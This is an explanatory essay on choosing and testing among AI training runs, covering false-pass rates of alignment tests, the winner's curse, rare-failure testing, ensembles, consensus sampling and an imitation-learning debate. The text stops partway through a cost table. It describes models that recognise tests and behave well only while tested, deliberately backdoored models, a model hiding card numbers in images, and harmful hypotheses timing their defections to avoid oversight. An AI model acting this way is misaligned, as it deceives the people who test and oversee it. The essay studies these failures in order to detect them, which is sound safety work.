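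The procedure resembles mutation testing in software, where engineers insert known bugs into a program to see how many their tests catch. A developer might train some models to flatter users, some to misbehave only after a certain trigger and others to seek power quietly, then give them the acceptance test. The share that pass is an estimate of f. Varying the strength of a flaw, say from appearing in 5% of conversations to 50%, shows how weak a flaw the test can still catch. The developer can also give two tests to the same flawed models. If both tests miss the same models, that is evidence of a shared blind spot.

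A developer must test many flawed models to show that a false-pass rate is very low. In MacDermott's example, a passing model is 95% likely to be aligned only if the false-pass rate f is about 0.5% or less. By the rule for runs without a failure, the developer would have to test 568 flawed models and see none pass to be 95% confident that f is that low. Each model would have to be a fresh draw from the range of flaws that matter, because the developer would learn little about other flaws from testing 568 copies of the same one.

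Sensitivity, s, is harder to measure because it requires models known to be aligned, and nobody can certify that a model is. But errors in s matter less than errors in the false-pass rate, f. For example, suppose a test has s at 90% and f at 0.53%, and a model that passes is aligned 95% of the time. If the true sensitivity is half as high, that probability falls to about 90%. If the true false-pass rate is ten times as high, it falls to 66%. A tenfold error is quite possible when the flawed models used to measure f differ from the ones that training produces by itself.

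This difference is the main weakness of the method. Developers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of and know how to produce. A flaw added by brief fine-tuning may also be easier to find than one that developed over a whole training run, in which case the measured false-pass rate would be too low. A reader of *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* made a stronger objection, that nobody can build a model organism of a strong schemer because by definition nobody could tell it from an aligned model. That goes too far, since developers who plant a flaw know it is there even when their test misses it.

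The estimate of the false-pass rate, f, is even less reliable when models know they are being tested. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its models reasoned more about how someone might be grading or monitoring them as reinforcement learning progressed. Such reasoning need not be harmful, but a misaligned model that recognises a test can behave well during it. If the deliberately flawed models don't recognise the test and the real candidates do, the measured f will be too low. Suppose f is 10% among the flawed models, but 30% of misaligned candidates recognise the test and pass it on purpose. The actual false-pass rate among misaligned candidates is then 37%, and a passing model in MacDermott's example has a 21% chance of being aligned instead of 50%.

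An estimate of f can also go out of date, because a later model may recognise a test that an earlier one took for real use. Penalising models for mentioning that they are being tested would risk repeating the result of Google's run, where models still recognised tests but stopped saying so. OpenAI is instead using its models' written reasoning to check other ways of detecting this awareness, while the reasoning still shows it.

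## How much testing it takes to find the acceptable candidate

A test can also be right on average but noisy. A candidate's score on 500 examples may differ from its true accuracy by a few percentage points. Unlike systematic errors, this noise shrinks with more testing. The amount of testing needed depends mostly on how close the candidates are in quality, and ruling out rare failures takes far more.

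### Confidence amplification

Confidence amplification is a standard method in learning theory for turning a learning algorithm that produces a good enough model half the time into a procedure that almost always does. *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The developer runs the algorithm k times on separate samples of training data, scores all k models on examples that no run has used, and keeps the model with the fewest errors.

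This can go wrong in two ways, so the developer allots half of the allowed failure probability, δ, to each. One is that no run produces an acceptable candidate, which has probability (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to δ/2 gives

k = ln(2/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p))

rounded up to a whole number. The other is that the scores are misleading. Let ε be the tolerated scoring error, meaning the largest acceptable difference between a candidate's score and its true accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, a score on m examples is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). The chance that at least one of k scores is that far off is at most k times as large, even though all the candidates take the same test. Setting 2k e^(−2mε²) equal to δ/2 and solving for m gives

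m = ln(4k/δ) / (2ε²)

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the developer needs 6 candidates and about 1,235 test examples. Testing 60 candidates would take about 1,695 examples, only 37% more for ten times as many candidates.

The winner may still be up to 2ε less accurate than the best candidate. With ε = 0.05, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% could both score 85%. Halving ε to 0.025 reduces the possible shortfall from 10 points to 5 but quadruples the test set to about 4,940 examples. A developer who needs 90% accuracy should then count only candidates with a true accuracy of at least 95% as successes when estimating p, so that the winner will meet the 90% requirement even if the scores are off by the full ε.

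The test set only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the number of evaluations grows much faster because every candidate is tested on every example. Six candidates on 1,235 examples make about 7,400 evaluations, and 60 candidates on 1,695 examples make about 102,000. The increase hardly matters for a small classifier, where collecting the labelled examples is the main expense, but it matters a lot if each evaluation is a long task for an AI agent.

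Confidence amplification also relies on the score to show which runs succeeded. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the developer can't tell. Each run produces a classifier with two error rates, one for false alarms and one for misses, and the run succeeds if this pair of rates falls within a target set. The developer can measure the rates but doesn't know the target set. The paper's method takes a kind of two-dimensional median of the results, and it needs each run to succeed with probability above 2/3. If the developer could recognise success, extra runs could make up for a recipe that works only 10% of the time.

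### Dropping weak candidates early

Giving every candidate the same long test wastes trials on obviously poor ones. Adaptive testing uses the results so far to choose which candidate to test next. For a fixed number of candidates, K, equal testing takes about K ln(K/δ)/ε² trials to find one within ε of the best, according to *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026). Median Elimination, which repeatedly tests the remaining candidates and discards the worse half, takes a number of trials proportional to K ln(1/δ)/ε², and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

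The number of candidates is often not fixed, because the developer can always train another. *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (Chandrasekaran and Karp, 2012) models this as an endless bag of coins. A share α of the coins are good and land heads with probability c + h, while the rest land heads with probability c − h. The player may toss any coin at any time and wants to find one that is good with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few tosses as possible. In model selection, a coin corresponds to a candidate, a toss to one test trial, and α to the success rate.

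The best strategy keeps a likelihood ratio, L, for each coin, which is the probability of its results so far if it is good divided by their probability if it is bad. An untossed coin has L = 1. Heads multiplies L by (c + h)/(c − h), and tails multiplies it by (1 − c − h)/(1 − c + h). The player always tosses the coin with the highest L and stops when one reaches

L ≥ (1 − α)(1 − δ) / (αδ)

which by Bayes' theorem is the point where the coin is good with probability 1 − δ. Since the bag always contains untossed coins with L = 1, the player drops any coin whose L falls below 1.

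Suppose 10% of candidates are acceptable, acceptable candidates pass 80% of trials, and the others pass 60%. For 95% confidence, the likelihood ratio L must reach 171. Each pass multiplies L by 4/3 and each failure halves it, so a candidate that fails its first trial is rejected immediately. Unacceptable candidates get about four trials each on average, and the whole search takes about 150. A fixed test that gives at least the same confidence would require 47 passes in 60 trials, and the search would take about 840 trials on average.

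However, Chandrasekaran and Karp count only tosses and ignore the cost of new coins. In this example, their rule discards nearly two thirds of the acceptable candidates after a few unlucky trials, so it needs about 27 candidates, compared with 14 for the fixed test. The rule is therefore cheaper overall only if training a candidate costs less than running about 50 trials. Training most large models costs far more than that, so the developer should run more trials on each candidate before dropping it.

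Chandrasekaran and Karp also prove that, for small enough δ, the average number of tosses is at most

(16/h²) × [(1 − α)/α + ln((1 − α)(1 − δ)/(αδ))]

This limit is very loose, at about 22,600 tosses in the example, but it shows how the number of tosses grows. The search gets longer in proportion to 1/α as good coins become rarer. Extra confidence adds only a logarithmic term, because the player only has to be sure about the coin they finally choose. In the example, reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% raises the average from about 150 trials to about 190.

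The player has to know α and both probabilities of heads to apply this rule. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016), written with the hiring of online workers in mind, gives procedures that work without this knowledge. They start by assuming that good coins are common and easy to recognise. If a search finds nothing, the next one assumes that good coins are rarer or harder to tell apart from the others, and uses a smaller share of δ. This increases the number of flips only by logarithmic factors. Not knowing these values is much more harmful to a developer who must fix the number of trials per candidate in advance. When the two pass rates are close, the total number of trials can then grow with the square of 1/α, so halving the share of good candidates can quadruple it.

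Real candidates rarely fall into just two kinds. Aziz and colleagues make no assumption about how quality varies and look for a candidate in the top fraction α, or within ε of it. They first draw (1/α) ln(2/δ) candidates, the rule that gave 74 for the top 5% with δ = 5%. They then keep a confidence interval for each candidate's quality. At each step they test the current leader and the rival whose interval reaches highest, stopping once the rival could be better by at most ε.

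For small δ, the number of tests is at worst proportional to

(1/α) × (1/ε²) × ln²(1/δ)

It is usually smaller, because the number of tests needed to rule out an option is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the leaders. An option 10 points behind takes about one twenty-fifth as many tests as one 2 points behind. One reason for the squared logarithm is that drawing enough options to be nearly sure of a good one usually produces several good ones, about 3.7 on average when δ = 5%, and the procedure then uses tests to choose among them. Aziz and colleagues leave open whether a procedure that draws all its options first can avoid this.

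### Finding a good candidate and proving it good

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are within ε of the best one. A developer who tests candidates in random order will find one of them after about ten tests. But proving that a candidate is within ε of the best requires testing all 1,000, because any untested candidate could be much better.

*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) turns this observation into bounds. Finding one of G good options among N takes a number of tests proportional to N/G, while proving that it is good takes a number proportional to N. The paper compares the two aims using 9,061 entries from a *New Yorker* caption contest, where readers had voted each caption funny or unfunny. In simulated voting, its method settled on good captions several orders of magnitude faster than a leading method designed to prove its answer. That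 leading method needed several million votes just to prove that a caption was within about 0.32 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The fast method gives no signal when it has succeeded, though. It always provides a current choice, and after some unknown number of tests that choice is good from then on, even if it changes. This is fine for someone who can keep testing and switch later, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know when to stop testing.

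Much of the difference in the amount of testing comes from defining "good" relative to the best option. With a fixed criterion, such as 90% accuracy, the developer only has to prove that the chosen candidate meets it. A batch with no acceptable candidate still requires a lot of testing, because the developer must test every candidate to establish that none qualifies. *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (2025) studies how to find one option above a threshold or report that none exists. Its method needs close to the least possible testing when no option qualifies or exactly one does.

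### Why the best score is too high

The candidate with the highest score is likely to be good but also likely to have been lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of exactly 80%. On 500 test examples, the standard deviation of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The table shows the average top score if the candidates' errors are independent.

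| Number of candidates | Top score, 500 examples | Top score, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 81.4% |

If the criterion is an accuracy of 83%, none of these candidates is acceptable. Each has about a 5% chance of scoring 83% or more on 500 examples, but the chance that at least one of 20 does is about 65%.

The developer can correct for this by testing the winner again on fresh examples. Its average score on these is 80%, because the new examples were not used to choose it. With 20 candidates and 500 examples, this adds 500 evaluations to the original 10,000. The second test set stays fresh only if the developer uses it once. If the winner fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same examples, then the third-place candidate, the developer is selecting on the second test set as well.

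The same examples are usually hard for all the candidates, so their scores rise and fall together, which reduces the inflation in the top score. If the correlation between scores is 0.5, the top score of 20 candidates is about 2.4 points too high instead of 3.3. Real differences in quality also reduce the inflation, because part of the winner's lead is then genuine. Jordan's image classifiers differed very little in real quality, so nearly all of the best seed's lead was luck.

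In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on public rankings of language models, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which they had results for 173 systems. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate was 0.9 points too high. That correction is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025. The data could not clearly separate the top 13 systems from one another.

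Their estimate needs no new test tasks. They repeatedly draw a random sample of the existing tasks, find the winner on that sample, and record how far its score there exceeds its score on the full set. The average excess, rescaled for the smaller sample, is the correction. To check it, they chose a winner on half the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and scored it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It is therefore useful when no fresh data exist, but a fresh test is better when the developer can run one.

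The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it from 0.9 to 0.3 points would take about nine times as many tasks, or 4,500.

### Reusing scores to check an update

Developers often keep training the model they selected and then must decide whether the updated version is better. Selection inflates the original model's score, so the usual advice is to discard that score and test both versions on fresh examples. Chen and Li (2026) show in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* that the old score can still be useful for this decision. When that score is too high, the update's apparent gain is usually too low, which makes the developer more cautious about accepting the update.

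Reusing the old results also saves evaluations, because the developer only has to run the new version on an old example but has to run both versions on a fresh one. With 256 new evaluations, the developer can compare the versions on 256 old examples or 128 fresh ones.

Chen and Li look only at examples that either the old model or the update gets right, but not both. If the update is no better than the old model, it is the correct one on each of these with a probability of at most one half. An update that corrects 16 of the old model's errors and introduces 6 new ones passes at the 5% level, because a fair coin gives at least 16 heads in 22 tosses only 2.6% of the time. An update with 15 corrections and 7 new errors fails, because the probability of at least 15 heads is 6.7%.

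This calculation is standard for fresh examples. Chen and Li prove that it also limits false upgrades to 5% on the examples used for selection, however strongly the candidates' errors are correlated. Their proof applies only when the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the developer selected the model with the highest score, and the developer fixed the data and settings for the update before seeing the selection scores. The last condition rules out designing the update to correct errors that the test revealed.

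In experiments on two language models with seven or eight billion weights, the selected model's score was 1.30 to 3.27 points too high on average, and the update's gain looked 1.07 to 1.75 points too small. On a task of sorting customers' banking questions by intent, the method accepted 22 of 24 updates designed to help and none of 24 designed to harm. A test on fresh examples with the same budget accepted 21 of the first group and none of the second. The method's advantage was clearer in 112 older cases where the updates helped but were harder to confirm. It accepted 99 of those, and the fresh test accepted 86.

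The guarantee covers one update at a time, so errors could still accumulate over a long series of updates. It also covers only whether the new version is better than the old one. The developer still needs a fresh test to find out whether either version meets a fixed criterion.

### Rare failures

The tests described so far estimate an average score. If the criterion is that a candidate almost never does something seriously wrong, a test may well find no failures, and the developer has to decide what to conclude from that.

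The rule for vouching for a recipe after runs without a failure also applies to independent trials of one finished candidate. To rule out a failure rate above q with 95% confidence, the number of trials without a failure, t, must satisfy

t ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

The constant depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which estimates how many records in a database match a description, uses 2.3/n for 90% confidence when a sample of n records contains no match.

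Short tests reveal almost nothing about rare failures. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), language models used a tool designed to fail at random. At failure rates of 1 in 1,000 or lower, the tool never failed in 90 sets of 50 trials. Rare successes are just as easy to miss. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports a random scheduler that never succeeded in 256 runs, although its true success rate was 1 in 70. The probability of that outcome was only 2.5%, but a developer who concluded from it that the scheduler could never succeed would have been wrong.

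Choosing among several candidates means that each one needs more trials. If 20 candidates all fail slightly more often than the limit allows, each still has nearly a 5% chance of getting through 3/q trials without a failure, so about one of them will probably pass. To keep the chance of even one such pass below 5%, the developer has to replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/20, which doubles the number of trials per candidate.

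| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials, one candidate | Clean trials each, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 597 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,989 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,912 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 6 million |

The developer can stop testing a candidate at its first failure, so bad candidates take few trials to eliminate. One that fails in 1% of trials will last about 100 trials on average, even if the full test has 2,995. Only candidates that might be acceptable need the full test, and no adaptive method can avoid it for the one the developer finally chooses.

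Many acceptable candidates will fail too. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of a test designed to rule out a failure rate of 1%, which a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes only about 22% of the time. A candidate with a true rate of 0.1% passes about 74% of the time. Allowing one failure lets more acceptable candidates pass, but the developer then needs about 4.7/q trials for the same confidence.

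These numbers are manageable for moderately rare failures. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a planned benchmark of AI agents that operate computer networks, allows for a few hundred runs per condition to show that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time. If an alignment criterion requires a rate below one serious betrayal per million interactions, the developer would need about three million trials without a betrayal for every candidate that seemed acceptable.

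The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies how to certify that an AI agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task, warns that such certificates depend on assumptions the tests don't check, and that changing them can substantially change the result. For example, 3,000 variations on ten prompts could be worth little more than ten independent trials, and ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 25%.

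## Combining candidates instead of choosing one

When testing can't show which candidates are acceptable, a developer could combine several into an ensemble that produces a single output. The developer then doesn't need to know which candidates are acceptable, but enough of those in the ensemble must be, and how many is enough depends on the method of combining them.

### Majority voting

The simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability a, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

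a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 3a² − 2a³

If a is 60%, the majority of three models is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 29 is right 86% of the time. If a is 40%, those figures fall to 35% and 14%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, showing that adding independent voters makes the majority more reliable if each voter is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time.

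Language models gain much less than this because they tend to get the same questions wrong. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, examined three models' predictions about shares. It calculates that the majority prediction would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. The majority was actually right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model alone.

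A larger panel may not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of two models have an average correlation of φ, then k models are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. On two other data sets the best member beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

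*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Better models won't necessarily solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models are more alike.

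Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate what happens as the number of voters grows without limit. If each is right with probability a and a common factor gives their judgements a correlation of ρ, the error rate of the majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models from different families, Li and Hai measured an average ρ of about 0.6. With a at 80%, an endless supply of such models would lower the error rate only from 20% to about 14%. Asking one model the same question several times achieved almost nothing.

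The developer can also require more or fewer votes than a majority. If wrongly approving something is much worse than wrongly rejecting it, the ensemble might approve only when nearly all members do. Li and Hai chose the threshold according to how bad each kind of error was, which reduced the average loss by 13% on four sets of approve-or-reject tasks. The reduction was 16% when they also took into account the errors that members shared.

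A majority vote can even do worse than the average model. Suppose 51 of 101 models get the same 20% of questions wrong and the other 50 get everything right. The average error rate is about 10%, but the majority's is 20%. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the majority's error rate is at most twice the average.

Voting usually helps when the networks classify images. Kim and colleagues found that a developer can predict the error rate of a larger group after training three classifiers. In their formula, the benefit from disagreement among N classifiers is proportional to (N − 1)/N, so three classifiers provide two thirds of the benefit that an unlimited number would, five provide 80% and ten provide 90%. The predictions were close to the measured error rates for all five combinations of network and data set that the researchers show.

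### Runs needed for several acceptable candidates

If a method needs s acceptable candidates instead of one, the developer has to train more. With independent runs and a known success rate p, the probability that n runs yield at least s acceptable candidates is

1 − Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = 0 to s − 1

The table gives the number of runs for an allowed failure probability of 5%, and the chance that acceptable candidates form a majority.

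| Success rate p | Runs for one | Runs for two | Runs for three | Majority of 3 acceptable | Majority of 11 acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 22% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 61 | 3% | 0.03% |

At p = 0.5, getting one acceptable candidate takes 5 runs, and getting three takes 11. More runs always raise the chance that the batch contains at least three acceptable candidates, but if p is below 0.5, they lower the chance that most of the batch is acceptable. In that case, an ensemble that needs most of its candidates to be acceptable is more likely to fail with 11 candidates than with three.

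An acceptance test can change this by raising the share of acceptable candidates before the developer combines them. In MacDermott's example, 10% of all candidates are aligned, but 90% of those that pass two independent tests are. The chance that most of three passing candidates are aligned is 97%, although finding three takes about 33 training runs on average. With only one of the tests, half of the passing candidates are aligned, so the chance that most of three are aligned is 50%, the same as for a single passing candidate.

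### Consensus sampling

Voting works badly for long outputs, because two models will almost never write the same long program. Reading the program may not help either, since a model can insert a security flaw that no inspection would find. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes comparing how likely each model was to write a given output. If several models would have written it with similar probability, it is unlikely to contain anything that only one of them would insert.

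The developer has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and allows up to R rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have written that output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
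4. If the output is rejected, start another round. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose there are three models and the developer assumes that two are safe. If all three would write the output with the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm always accepts the output. If one would write it half the time and the other two once in a million times, the ratio is about six in a million.

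The paper proves that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In any one round, the chance that the algorithm draws and accepts a particular output equals the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to that output. This can't exceed the average over the s safest models, and R rounds multiply it by at most R. If each safe model produces an output with a hidden flaw once in a million times and R is 10, the ensemble produces one at most once in 100,000 times, even if the other models are hostile. The developer doesn't have to know which models are safe or define in advance what counts as unsafe.

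This guarantee holds even with s = 1, which would need only five runs at p = 0.5. However, a single unsafe model could then make the ensemble abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the others would write. To limit abstention, the safe models have to form a majority, and their outputs have to overlap. With s = 3 and 11 candidates at p = 0.5, there is a 97% chance that enough models are safe for the guarantee to be useful, but eight hostile models could still make the ensemble abstain every time.

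The overlap between safe models is the lowest probability that any of them gives to each possible output, summed over all outputs. It ranges from 0, for models that never write the same thing, to 1, for identical models. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the ensemble abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds. It takes 29 rounds to bring this limit below 5%, and the ensemble is then guaranteed only to be at most 29 times as risky as the safe models.

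Kalai and colleagues tried the method on an image generator. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one over 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. This was an easy case, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

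Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, because small differences in style add up. Overlap is more likely for yes-or-no answers and chemical formulas. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a small model, too weak to hide anything, could write the answer using short hints from larger ones. Using models from a single pretraining run should also increase overlap, but Chang and colleagues found that such models have nearly the same safety failures. If all the models would comply with the same harmful request, consensus sampling would let the answer through.

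A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), criticises the method for abstaining often and for being vulnerable when unsafe models work together to make safe outputs look unlikely. Its own version never abstains, and after R rejections it returns one of the rejected outputs. This makes the ensemble more useful, but it adds a term to the limit on risk, equal to the chance that all R rounds fail times the chance that the fallback is unsafe. When the models hardly overlap, nearly all the rounds fail, so the added term could be large in the cases where abstaining gives the most protection.

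### Asking a human when hypotheses disagree

Another option is to ask a person whenever the candidates disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an algorithm in which the candidates are hypotheses about how a particular person, the demonstrator, would act. The algorithm gives each hypothesis a prior weight and updates the weights using Bayes' theorem each time the demonstrator acts.

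At each step, the algorithm ranks the hypotheses by weight. A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. For each possible action, the algorithm finds the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to that action, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the algorithm asks the demonstrator to act.

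For example, suppose one leading hypothesis predicts action A with 70% probability and action B with 30%, while another gives 60% and 40%. The algorithm takes A with probability 60%, takes B with probability 30% and asks for help 10% of the time. If any leading hypothesis gives an action zero probability, the algorithm never takes that action without help. A single correct hypothesis among the leaders can therefore block a harmful action, however much probability the others give it. This is the same rule as one round of consensus sampling with s = 1, except that the algorithm asks a person for help where the ensemble would have abstained.

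Let w be the prior weight of the correct hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays among the leaders for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so setting α to a hundredth of w gives 99% confidence. They also prove that requests for help become rarer over time. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and there are A possible actions, then the expected value of Σ θ_t³ is at most

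A α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

As long as the correct hypothesis stays among the leading hypotheses, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the algorithm in charge, though the proven limit on its probability is much looser.

In a simulation, the algorithm learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting from about half a million hypotheses. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The algorithm asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. Cohen and colleagues also cite experiments by other researchers in which an imitator became more robust when it deferred to the demonstrator whenever an ensemble of learned models disagreed.

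The proofs assume that one of the hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The developer also has to guess w to set α. If α is a fixed fraction of w and w is small, the limit on requests for help grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w makes the limit about 16 times as large. Even if the method works, an imitator can't do much that its demonstrator couldn't.

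### The dispute over description length

Cohen presented the algorithm to alignment researchers in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). In the discussion, Paul Christiano objected that it might need far too much help. A harmful hypothesis could predict the demonstrator perfectly until some moment and then predict something catastrophic. If this moment were different for each harmful hypothesis, the algorithm would have to request help at each of those moments, and each answer would eliminate only one hypothesis. The number of requests would then be roughly the number of harmful hypotheses that rank above the correct one. Cohen agreed that the algorithm could do no better in this worst case, and that the limit in the paper was even worse.

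Christiano argued that this number could be enormous. Suppose the prior weight of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in its description, and the shortest harmful hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the intended one. Adding 100 bits to the harmful hypothesis gives 2^100 variants that are no longer than the intended one, so about 2^100 harmful hypotheses could rank at least as high as the intended one. If the extra bits did nothing, all the variants would fail together and one request would eliminate them. But the bits could also set when each variant turns harmful. At a billion requests per second, 2^100 requests would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe. Christiano thought a 100-bit gap quite possible, because it would be a tiny fraction of a model that takes a trillion bits to describe.

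Cohen replied that most wrong hypotheses would be eliminated much faster. At first, any ordinary observation would contradict at least half of the hypotheses ranked above the correct one, so the number of observations needed would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. The slow phase would start only once the remaining hypotheses all predicted the demonstrator well. Christiano agreed that there would be a fast phase, but the slow phase still has to end before the algorithm can work without constant help, and its length depends on how many harmful hypotheses remain.

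Cohen also doubted that harmful hypotheses would be shorter. A harmful hypothesis has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it. The part that computes the demonstrator's action should be shorter than the whole, and would be a harmless hypothesis on its own. Christiano answered that part of a computation can have a longer description than the whole. A short program can produce a much longer program and then run it, so a short harmful hypothesis might derive an accurate model of the demonstrator that would take more bits to write down directly. Christiano added that if Cohen were right, developers could use the shortest hypothesis and wouldn't need the algorithm. Cohen thought it more likely that the shortest hypothesis would be harmless, and meant the algorithm as protection in case it wasn't.

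They also disagreed about timing. Cohen expected many harmful hypotheses to act at the same moments, because some moments offer much better opportunities than others. One request for help would then eliminate many of them. Spreading out their attempts would use up the demonstrator's patience, but no single hypothesis would benefit from doing its share. Christiano replied that the algorithm is almost certain to ask for help when many hypotheses act at once, so a competent one would choose a moment when fewer do. Cohen answered that the algorithm asks for help whenever a leading hypothesis departs from the others, so that moment wouldn't be safe either.

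The discussion didn't settle how large the gap in description length is or which side it favours. Hubinger's argument that training favours schemers because their goals are simpler depends on a similar comparison. If the gap were 100 bits in favour of harmful models and training selected models by simplicity, the success rate p would be about 2^−100, and training more candidates would be as hopeless as asking for more help. No one has measured the gap for a real system, and Cohen doubted that a formal proof could do much more than assume the favourable case.

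Cohen has continued to defend imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction, including one Christiano made in 2016. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025), Cohen and three colleagues propose a similar caution for reinforcement learning, summed up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The forum post *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* also favours imitation but concedes that harmful goals arising inside a faithful imitator remain a problem.

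### Releasing many AIs at once

All these methods keep an unacceptable candidate from acting alone. A riskier idea is to release many different AIs in the hope that some are aligned and restrain the rest. Its supporters reason that the aligned AIs would all work towards the same goal, while the misaligned ones would have goals that differ from each other and might get in each other's way.

The main objection is that one aligned AI doesn't undo what the others do. If a single misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, every AI has to be aligned. For n independent AIs, each aligned with probability p, the chance of that is p^n. If p is 90%, ten AIs are all aligned only 35% of the time. If p is 10%, the chance is one in ten billion. The basic formula gives the chance that at least one AI is aligned, which helps only if the developer can keep the others from acting.

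The aligned AIs might be able to protect people if no single AI were powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. But releasing more AIs doesn't raise the share that are aligned. 1,000 aligned AIs facing 9,000 misaligned ones are outnumbered by the same ratio as one facing nine. A conflict between them could do great harm, and a misaligned AI might threaten people to gain leverage over the AIs that care about them. If the AIs turn out either all aligned or all misaligned, releasing more wouldn't improve the odds.

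## What extra training runs cost

Whether a developer picks one candidate or combines several, each one takes money and time to train and test. If training a candidate costs C and testing it costs T, then n candidates cost

n(C + T)

The cost of extra runs hardly matters for a small model such as BERT-base. For the largest language models, C is hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a developer who needs 29 candidates will want a cheaper way to get them or a better training recipe.

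### All at once or one at a time

A developer who trains all n candidates in parallel pays for every one but waits only as long as a single run takes. Training them one after another and stopping at the first one that passes the acceptance test takes 1/r runs on average, where r is the share of candidates that pass. This costs less but takes much longer.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the model's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of these ranges, including about 63,000 chips running for four months, give a cost of roughly $400 million.

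Suppose that testing adds $10 million and one month per candidate, that p is 10%, and that the test is always right. Each plan in this table has at least a 95% chance of producing an acceptable model:

| Plan | Average cost | Average time | Longest time | Chips in use at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
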